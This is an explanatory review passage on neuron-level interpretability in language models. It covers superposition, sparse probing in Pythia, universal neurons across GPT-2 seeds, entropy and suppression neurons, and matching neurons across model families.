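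Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five neurons and this extra ReLU on ten features of decreasing importance. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

| How often each feature is active | Features stored | What the five neurons do |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of the time | 5 | Each neuron represents one feature |
| About 20% to 50% | 6 | Three represent one feature each, and two share three features |
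| About 5% to 8% | 8 | All are polysemantic |
| 4% or less | 10 | Each feature activates its own pair of neurons |

In the second row, three features share two neurons. One feature activates both neurons, and each of the others activates just one. In the last row, five neurons form ten pairs, enough for each feature to have its own. The nonlinearity makes it useful to align features with neurons, but there are still more features than neurons. When features are rare enough, occasionally confusing two of them does less harm than leaving one out.

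Copying an input does not require a nonlinearity in the middle, so this network is a flawed model of real ones. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, a task that does need the ReLU. The results were similar. Each neuron represented one feature when features were common, but every neuron mixed features heavily when they were active 0.1% of the time. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. The top-activating examples of such a neuron would nearly all fit one label, while its weaker activations would not, a pattern researchers often see in language models.

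In the toy models, features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, and features that often occur together tend to be perpendicular. Two networks trained on similar data might therefore mix the same features. If so, finding the same neuron in both networks would not prove that it has only one meaning.

### Looking for superposition in Pythia

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, tested this on the Pythia language models using sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use all the neurons in a layer, but a $k$-sparse probe can use at most $k$ of them. With $k=1$, it finds the one neuron that best predicts the property. If accuracy rises a lot as $k$ increases, the information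 is probably spread over several neurons.

The team probed for more than 100 features in MLP neurons, just after the nonlinearity, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results depend heavily on the counterexamples in the dataset. For instance, a probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may just find a neuron for people rather than politicians in particular.

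One neuron was often enough to detect a property of a whole passage. Besides the French and Go neurons described earlier, the team found one that responds to US patent documents. These are the study's best candidates for monosemantic neurons, but even they don't match their labels exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in non-French text, and many of the programming language neurons don't respond to code comments.

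The team got a different result for word combinations, which they tested with 21 phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word after a different word. Many single neurons did almost perfectly on this test but, as described in the previous section, were polysemantic.

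For "social security", the researchers found three such neurons in one layer. Each responds more to the phrase than to word pairs that contain only one of its words. But unrelated text can activate each neuron even more strongly, so labelling any one of them "social security" would be wrong for much of the text that activates it. The unrelated text differs from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed.

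Two-word phrases are well suited to this kind of sharing. Only one can end at a given token, so two are never active together and the half-strength problem in the triangle does not arise. French text, however, can be about almost any topic, and a model may have to build up evidence gradually that the text is French.

The features might be spread across neurons because their directions don't line up with individual neurons, rather than because the layer lacks space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best directions from a random set of axes. Single neurons detected the phrases better. This result contrasts with the BERT experiment and supports the view that MLP neurons are more meaningful than arbitrary directions. However, the task was easy because the probe only had to tell each phrase from others that shared a word with it.

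The weights provide indirect support. A neuron that has to filter out many weak overlaps needs a large negative bias, and large input weights to keep the real signal above zero. The team found this combination much more often in roughly the first quarter of the layers, where it also found the phrase neurons.

They did not count more features than neurons. They argue that there must be more features, because GPT-3 has roughly five million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. This is plausible, but 21 phrases in a layer with thousands of neurons can't establish it.

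A larger model doesn't necessarily have cleaner neurons either. Some features, such as certain facts about people, were easy to read from a single neuron in the larger models but not in the smaller ones, while parts of speech were about as easy to read at every size. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that broad features can split, so that a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals where a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. If so, a label from a small model can fail in a larger one because the larger model separates cases that the small one groups together.

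### Other reasons for several meanings

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because several other causes can make a neuron look polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) suggests that superposition may cause only some polysemantic neurons, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

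The simplest explanation for neurons that respond to several features is a rotation, which can occur even when a layer has enough dimensions for every feature. If two features each have their own neuron and their directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back separates the features completely. If one rotation of a layer gave every feature its own unit, superposition would not be needed to explain the mixing, but no such rotation exists when features outnumber dimensions.

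A neuron can also come to represent two features by accident during training, even when the network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that the random starting weights in such networks sometimes favoured the same neuron for two features, and training could then preserve the overlap. Retraining from other random starting weights would help identify these accidents, because accidental combinations should change, while combinations that depend on the data may return.

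Some calculations need a mixture. A network can multiply two numbers with the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

Neurons that compute the first term have one clear meaning, the sum of $x$ and $y$. They respond when either number is large, so someone testing $x$ and $y$ separately would call them polysemantic. There is no superposition, because only two quantities are involved.

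Compositional codes are harder to rule out, because they can produce the same probing results as superposition. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model might represent a living female footballer with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing football. A probe would then do badly with one neuron and well with three, as it does for "social security". Other inputs should reveal the difference, because the neuron for being alive should also respond to living men who have never played football, while a neuron in superposition should respond to unrelated things.

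A code can also be less meaningful than this. Suppose a network numbers eight people from 0 to 7 in binary and uses one neuron for each of the three digits. The middle neuron is active for people 2, 3, 6 and 7, who may have nothing in common. Whether this counts as superposition depends on whether the features are the eight people or the three digits. The network may also represent a concept as a curve or a region instead of a direction, and then counting directions would not be enough to determine whether it uses superposition.

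Sometimes a neuron that looks polysemantic has a single meaning that the researcher has missed. A neuron for mammals would look polysemantic to anyone who had seen whales, bats and mice but had never heard of the category. Olah and colleagues looked for such a common concept in the neuron that responds to cats and cars, and found none. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, points out that if the neuron detected sleekness, for example, it should also have responded to ferrets and snakes.

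In language models, the common element may just be a word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared neuron activations for two kinds of sentence pairs. Some pairs shared a word with different meanings, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money. Others used different words with the same meaning. They tested 407 ambiguous words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, sharing a word made the activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of activation.

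A standard score marked some neurons as polysemantic, and about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons shared a word. This figure applies only to text chosen for its ambiguous words, so the effect on ordinary text is probably smaller. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for GPT-2, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the marked neurons were no longer marked as polysemantic. They consider their correction conservative, but it leaves most of the polysemanticity unexplained.

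Direct evidence for superposition has to meet a higher standard. Shi and colleagues require that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature accurately. To show that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, researchers must also count the features that pass this test. They can do this in a toy model, but nobody has the true list of features for a language model. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the missing directions, but these can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their results don't establish that it is present.

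Results can be misleading even when the features are known. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to 100 features. The network did better than it could have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the task also contained an unintended linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixture and changed the training objective to penalise large errors more heavily. Their network did share neurons between features, with five to seven neurons per feature and ten to twelve features per neuron. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to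 the second feature in every pair they tested.

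## Five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random start

Retraining a network from different starting weights could help separate the meanings a neuron has by accident from those the data produce. But a researcher would first have to find the corresponding neuron in the retrained network, and the neuron's number doesn't help. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of one GPT-2 model is usually unrelated to neuron 945 in layer 23 of another, even if both models have the same design and learned from the same text.

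The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two neurons. On some input, the first has an activation of 0.2 and an output weight of 2, and the second has an activation of 0.3 and an output weight of 3. Together they contribute 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. Now swap them, so that each neuron takes its input weights, bias and output weight to its new place. The layer contributes 0.9 + 0.4, which is still 1.3, and the two versions agree on every other input too. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. In the notation used for GPT-2 above, any reordering $\pi$ of a layer's neurons satisfies

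$$\sum_j \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{\pi(j)}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_j \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{j}\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

This is usually called permutation symmetry, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits it to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ equivalent orderings. That is 6 for three neurons, and a number with about 13,020 digits for the 4,096 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 Medium. Which ordering training ends at depends on the random start.

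Two networks with very different weights may therefore be close to shuffled copies of each other. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) present three algorithms that reorder one network's units to line up with another's. They applied these to pairs of image networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and could then move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's without the error rising. They also give a counterexample showing that this does not always work. The result also does not establish that every neuron in one network has a counterpart with the same meaning in the other.

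### Matching neurons by what activates them

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in different models by comparing which text activates each neuron. They used models from Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre that had trained GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium five times each with different seeds. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The researchers ran 100 million tokens from the Pile through the five Medium models, labelled a to e, and compared every neuron in model a with every neuron in the other four. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons, so each pair of models gives about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons. Storing all the activations of two models would take about 79 terabytes, so the researchers kept running totals and calculated the correlations from those.

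Let $\mathbf{v}^i$ be the list of neuron $i$'s activations over all the tokens. Its covariance with neuron $j$ in another model is the average, over tokens, of the product of the two neurons' distances from their own means. Dividing this by both standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\mathbf{v}^i,\mathbf{v}^j)}{\operatorname{sd}(\mathbf{v}^i)\,\operatorname{sd}(\mathbf{v}^j)}$$

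This is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. It is still 1 if one neuron's activations are always twice as large as the other's.

Most interesting neurons are inactive on most tokens, so the correlation between two of them mainly reflects how often their rare activations coincide. If two neurons that are either on or off are each on for 10 tokens in every 1,000, and six of those tokens are the same, their correlation is about 0.6. Neurons with a high correlation can still differ in meaning. If the second neuron is on for the same ten tokens as the first and for one unrelated token, the correlation is 0.95.

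With 98,304 candidates, the best match may look good even if no neuron in the other model does the same job, so Gurnee and colleagues needed a baseline. They multiplied the activations in each layer of the other model by a matrix of random numbers, which is roughly a random rotation, so each baseline unit is a random mixture of the layer's neurons. If the neurons in a layer were no more special than any other set of axes, a neuron in model a would match these mixtures about as well as it matches real neurons.

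The score for neuron $i$ is its excess correlation, averaged over the four other models:

$$\text{excess}_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{m=b}^{e}\bigl(\text{best}_i(m) - \text{base}_i(m)\bigr)$$

Here $\text{best}_i(m)$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any real neuron in model $m$, and $\text{base}_i(m)$ is its highest correlation with any of the random mixtures. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four models have correlations of 0.82, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.76, which average 0.79, and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.20. Its excess correlation is 0.79 − 0.20 = 0.59. The researchers call a neuron universal if this score is above 0.5, so this one would qualify. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

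The baseline fairly tests whether single neurons are special, but not whether the other model has the same information. Deliberately chosen mixing weights could often produce a combination of neurons that matches much better than a random one. A neuron with a low score may therefore represent something that the other four models also represent, spread over several of their neurons.

### How many neurons have a counterpart

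| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

The paper reports 1.23% for GPT-2 Medium, but 1,253 out of 98,304 is 1.27%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion. In all three models, well over 90% of neurons have no close counterpart by this measure.

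The models had the same architecture and training data, and only the seed differed. Researchers who want to reuse a neuron label usually face larger changes, such as a different size, dataset or design. Gurnee and colleagues chose the smallest change to get a rough upper limit on how well neurons would match across larger ones. Others have since applied the same correlation to models that differ in more than their seed, as in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026).

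The high figure for GPT-2 Small is puzzling because the model has three-eighths as many neurons as GPT-2 Medium but more universal ones in total. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The two models differ in their training data and in how they represent a token's position, among other things, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

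A neuron that has a match in one of the other models tends to have a match in all of them. For each neuron, the researchers found the best correlation in each of the other four models. The gap between the highest and lowest of these four values averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over universal ones. The best match is also usually at a similar depth in the network, which suggests that neurons specialise by layer in much the same way in each training run.

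Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. Their results support this, but they measure only the strictest kind of universality, in which individual parts match. The paper distinguishes this from other kinds, since two networks can behave the same way, run the same algorithm or represent the same information without having the same neurons. Earlier work on image networks, which the paper cites, found that separately trained networks learned the same low-dimensional spaces of activity but used different axes for them. The score of 1.27% suggests that a catalogue of one model's neurons would be of little use for another model, but it doesn't show how alike the five models are in other respects.

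### What universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons tend to have large weights and a large negative bias, so they are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active. For most other neurons, the sum before the nonlinearity follows a bell curve, as a sum of many small, unrelated contributions would. The researchers expected a neuron with one meaning to look like the universal neurons. However, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported large input weights and negative biases in the same early layers as its phrase neurons, which were polysemantic. These statistics are therefore good evidence that a neuron is selective, but weaker evidence that it has only one meaning.

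To find out what the universal neurons respond to, the team first inspected many of them by hand. They then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test is a yes-or-no label for every token, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun", and the score is the share of a neuron's variance that the label accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

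Here $y$ is the label, $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens that have it, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations. Suppose 5% of tokens have the label, the neuron's activation averages 2 on those and 0 on the rest, and the variance within each group is 0.1. The total variance is 0.29, and the score is 1 − 0.1/0.29, or about 0.66. Unlike a list of top-activating examples, this score uses every token, so a label that is too broad or too narrow gets a lower score.

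| Family | What activates the neuron | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | The most common family, mainly in the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | Covers 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as a comma | Most common in layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far the token is from the start of the text | Mainly in layers 0 to 2 |
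| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Spread through the network |
| Semantic | A topic, place or type of text | Includes neurons for Canada, Japan, Latin America and medical text |

Most of these are simple properties of the text. The semantic neurons are closest to what people usually hope to find, but the researchers say they probably missed many because it is hard to write an automatic test for a topic. The families therefore cover only the neurons that the tests could detect, and their relative sizes are weak evidence of what all 1,253 neurons do.

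Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates in the same model. Several neurons may respond to the same word, and Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of the text. This is odd because one neuron with larger output weights could apparently replace several copies. But very few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights. The researchers take this as a sign that the copies may respond alike to common inputs but have different rare meanings, or that they make partly independent errors that cancel out when the model adds their outputs. If the first explanation is right, some universal neurons match across models only in their most frequent meaning. As in the example of the eleven tokens, differences in the rarer meanings would barely affect the correlation.

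### When universal neurons appear in training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five GPT-2 Small models through training. They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 (25%, 50% and 75% of the way through).

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
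| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the growth is over by the first checkpoint examined, at 100,000 steps. Training for three times as long raises the share at the 0.5 threshold by only about one percentage point. It is still unknown when in those first 100,000 steps the neurons appear, but each Stanford run includes more than 600 checkpoints, which could be used to find out.

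The choice of threshold affects the share of neurons counted as universal far more than the training step does. At 300,000 steps, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share from 2.41% to 11.33%. The finding that one to five per cent of neurons are universal therefore depends partly on the threshold researchers chose. The 5.71% is also not comparable with the 4.16% from the earlier study. Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately and averaged the shares, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over four models before applying the threshold. The newer study also used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million.

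More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the middle layers. Some of the neurons that stopped counting as universal probably fell just below the threshold without changing what they respond to. So within a single training run, a label from an early checkpoint has a good chance of still applying later, at least for this small group.

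Nandan and colleagues also set universal neurons to zero and found that the models' predictions changed substantially, most of all when those neurons were in the first layer. This is useful evidence that the models rely on the shared neurons. They also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons made little difference, which is harder to accept because it would mean switching off about 94% of the neurons in the MLP blocks. Elsewhere they refer to a control group of non-universal neurons, and zeroing only a small group would explain the result much better.

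### Reading a neuron's effect on the next word

A neuron's output weights show what it does to the model's prediction. The coordinates of the residual stream are different in every training run, but the vocabulary is the same. Researchers can therefore compare neurons from two models by translating their output weights into effects on tokens, without matching any activations.

The translation is the multiplication described earlier, $\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, where $\mathbf{W}_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to predict words. The result is the amount each unit of the neuron's activation adds to every token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the matrix has rows (1, 0) for "1970", (0.9, 0.1) for "1984" and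 (0, 1) for "cat". A neuron with output weights (2, 0) adds 2, 1.8 and 0 to the three logits per unit of activation, so it promotes years.

Real weights need some preparation first. Before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Researchers usually merge these learned numbers into the next matrix. They also subtract the average from the neuron's output weights, since LayerNorm would remove it anyway. Then they centre the unembedding, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Skipping these steps could lead someone to mistake a constant shift for a strong effect.

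GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so the researchers summarised each neuron's effects on them with three statistics. Variance measures how large the effects are overall. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve, measures how concentrated they are in a few tokens. Skew shows whether the extreme effects are positive or negative. If a neuron adds the same amount to 300 year tokens and nothing to the others, the kurtosis is about 165 and the skew is strongly positive. Gurnee and colleagues call this a prediction neuron, and one they found promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050. A suppression neuron, such as one that makes tokens with an opening bracket less likely, also has high kurtosis but a negative skew. A partition neuron raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest. In one example, the two parts are tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't. If the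 two parts were the same size and the effects on them were equally strong, the kurtosis would be only 1.

Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers fit one of these three descriptions. The researchers then calculated the same statistics for every neuron in all five Medium models. Prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the middle of the network, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons near the end. This pattern hardly varies between seeds, and the researchers found much the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It also fits Gerstner and Schütze's finding that late neurons tend to remove what they detect. The mix of neuron types in each layer was therefore similar across seeds, sizes and two model families, although nearly 99% of the individual neurons in GPT-2 Medium had no counterpart even in the same model trained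 from another seed.

Suppression neurons also show why reading only activations or only weights can mislead. A neuron that suppresses years activates far more often when the next token is a year. Someone who saw only its top-activating examples might conclude that it predicts years, but its output weights make years less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they keep the prediction neurons from raising the probability of a year too far. They found many neurons of both types for the same set of tokens, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

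Some output weights affect attention heads rather than token predictions. Attention heads often put nearly all their attention on the marker at the start of the text. In GPT-2 Medium this effectively switches a head off, because the vector that the median head copies from the marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A neuron can therefore suppress a head by adding something to the stream that increases the head's attention to the marker. To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied output weights by the matrix that determines what a head attends to, and compared the result with the marker's vector. They then removed the contribution of neuron 3594 in layer 4 to one head in layer 5. When the neuron had been active, the head's attention to the marker fell and its output grew. The neuron's effect on the vocabulary would not have shown this role.

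### The neuron that appears to do nothing

Neuron 945 in layer 23 of model a is in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 23. No attention head or MLP block comes after it, so it can affect the output only through the final residual stream. Yet its effects on the logits have the lowest variance of any neuron in the model, which makes it look useless on the vocabulary test.

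The researchers became suspicious because of the size of the neuron's weights, the 15th largest in the model. GPT-2's training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so large weights are unlikely to last unless they help the model enough to outweigh the penalty. Their explanation depends on the division inside LayerNorm. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding matrix hardly uses. This increases the stream's standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides everything else in it by a larger number, and all the logits shrink.

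If the added vector is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and 1.73 times as long, the standard deviation doubles, because the squares of the lengths add up: 1 + 3 = 4, and the square root of 4 is 2. Here is the effect on a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 87% | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 2 | 12% | 1 | 24% |
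| Third | 0 | 2% | 0 | 9% |

The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident. Its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, has nearly doubled. Gurnee and colleagues call 945 an entropy neuron. They tested this by fixing its activation at increasing values and doing the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As 945's activation rose, the LayerNorm divisor and the entropy both increased dramatically, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. Neuron 2882 in layer 22 writes in almost the opposite direction and lowers the entropy.

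The evidence for neuron 945's normal role was incomplete. Forcing a neuron to take a value doesn't establish what the model uses it for, and raising 945's activation sometimes reduced the entropy. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained much of the mechanism. They set each of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small to its average activation and measured how much the model's error changed, then repeated this with the LayerNorm divisor held fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 random neurons, but for the entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much or most of the effect.

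GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on any logit. The team also found that the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Researchers can therefore search for entropy neurons in any model without knowing their numbers, and the team found them in five model families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2), in models with up to 7 billion parameters. As with the layer pattern, the role and the mechanism carry over, but researchers still have to locate the neurons in each model.

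One passage of ordinary text contained the misspelling "mesotheraphy" for "mesotherapy". After "Mes", GPT-2 Small confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy", but the activation of entropy neuron 2378, in the last layer, reduced the penalty for the mistake. Across many tokens, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but greatly reduced the penalty for confident errors. Its role was clearest on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues showed the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

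To read neuron 945 correctly, a researcher must know three things that its weights and examples don't show: that large weights with no apparent use are suspicious under weight decay, that LayerNorm divides by a quantity the neuron itself can change, and that shrinking all the logits flattens the probabilities. Even experts can miss the neuron's effect on the divisor, because a standard method called direct logit attribution treats the divisor as fixed. The resulting error affects more than a few unusual neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method's estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small were off by an average of 49% of the true effect.

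Baroni and colleagues also removed the mechanism by replacing each LayerNorm division with division by a fixed number, retraining the model a little after each replacement. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer had any effect, and the model was overconfident. Part of the change came from the retraining, since the neurons also had less effect, though still some, in a control model that kept LayerNorm.

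The same study also shows when a neuron's number does carry over. In OpenAI's original GPT-2 Medium, the top three entropy neurons are 1083, 1108 and 3144, not 945, although Stanford's model has the same design. Both retrained versions kept the original numbers, because retraining started from the original weights and nothing in it would reorder the neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) similarly found that language models had most of the same entropy neurons before and after the extra training that turns them into assistants. A label for a specific neuron can therefore be worth keeping for later versions of the same model, even if it is worthless for a model trained from scratch.

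Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons whose weights are easy to misread. These token frequency neurons change each logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the general frequencies of words, because on average the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur. The output weights correctly show which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses, but its effect on the overall predictions depends on the bias towards common tokens in the rest of the model.

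### Several sets of tokens in one neuron

The vocabulary test is also hard to use on a neuron that promotes several unrelated sets of tokens, since they all appear in one list. Avrahamy and colleagues developed their search for peaked patterns in a neuron's weights, called ROTATE, for this case. It measures peakedness by kurtosis, the same statistic that identifies prediction neurons. They compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 7B and 95% of them in OLMo 7B. For a neuron with weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, ROTATE finds each new vector $\mathbf{v}$ by minimising

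$$L = -\lambda\,\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{v})\bigr) + 1 - \cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{v})$$

The first term rewards a vector that affects a few tokens strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that reward. The rest penalises vectors that point away from the original weights. Without the penalty, the search could find a neat set of tokens unrelated to the neuron. The researchers call each result a vocabulary channel.

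They tested whether the channels matter by removing them one at a time from the neuron's weights. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, removing a channel from the input weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on that channel's texts and left it almost unchanged on the others. For output weights, they had the model describe the neuron's vector in words. Removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% rarer in the descriptions, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common on average, with wide variation between cases. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible list of tokens, because it shows that removing one of a neuron's meanings leaves the rest mostly intact.

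The channels don't cover everything. A language model was given a text that strongly activated a neuron and five descriptions, one of the matching channel and four from other neurons. It picked the right one 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Descriptions assembled from the channels also did better than descriptions written from top-activating examples in most comparisons, especially for moderate activations, where the usual method is weakest. This suggests that weights can correct some of the errors that come from looking only at the strongest examples.

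ROTATE works best in the middle and later layers, where the residual stream is closest to the form that the unembedding matrix takes as input. It also assumes that a neuron's function shows up as a set of tokens. It would probably fail on a neuron like 945, because it searches for a few strongly affected tokens and that neuron's vector hardly affects any.

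## Matching neurons across model families and sizes

The five GPT-2 models shared a design and training text. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues matched neurons between models that different organisations had designed and trained on different data (*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*). They call the pairs Rosetta neurons, a term from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which found such pairs in image models. Two neurons form a pair if each is the other's closest match, measured by the same correlation between activations as in the GPT-2 study.

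Here is the rule applied to three neurons in model A and three in model B, with made-up correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A1 and B1 are a pair. A2 has a correlation of 0.7 with B1 but no partner, because B1's closest match is A1. A3 and B3 are a pair even though their correlation is only 0.4, because neither has a better match. The rule therefore leaves out near-duplicates. It also sets no minimum correlation, so a Rosetta neuron would not always pass the threshold for a universal neuron in GPT-2.

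Different model families also split text into different tokens. "JavaScript" may be a single token in one model but two tokens, "Java" and "Script", in another. In that case, the researchers average the second model's two activations and compare the result with the first model's single activation.

### More matches but a smaller share

The language models came from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. These models had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The team paired models of similar size, such as Pythia-160M with the smallest GPT-2, and OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B. They ran about 10 million tokens of the Pile through both models and counted the pairs of neurons. They also used 50,000 generated images to match image generators with image recognition models, which had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

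The number of Rosetta neurons $R$ grew as a power of the number of neurons $N$:

$$R = cN^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and images. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches ($10^{0.6} \approx 4$), so the share of neurons with a match falls to about 40% of what it was. The largest language models have 50 times as many neurons as the smallest, so they would have about ten times as many matches, and the share would be about a fifth as large.

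Gurnee and colleagues found fewer matching neurons in the larger of two GPT-2 models, but that doesn't directly conflict with this growth because they compared only those two sizes and defined a match differently.

A larger model has more neurons that could match by accident, so Dravid and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they matched untrained networks and found few matches, with no steady rise as size increased. In the second, they matched trained models but shuffled the token positions in one of them. Each neuron kept the same set of activations, but its activation on one word was now compared with another neuron's activation on an unrelated word. This left roughly 20 to 100 matches, again with no steady rise. The real matches therefore depend on neurons responding to the same text. The controls don't establish that matched neurons have the same meaning, because loosely related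 responses can also produce a match.

The growth pattern did not depend on how strict the matching rule was. Accepting pairs that were among each other's closest few matches produced more pairs, but the exponent stayed in a similar range. The power laws fit the data very closely, but each curve has only three to six points, and a power law will nearly always appear to fit three smoothly rising points well. The decline in the share of matching neurons is better supported than any particular exponent, since it holds for several combinations of families.

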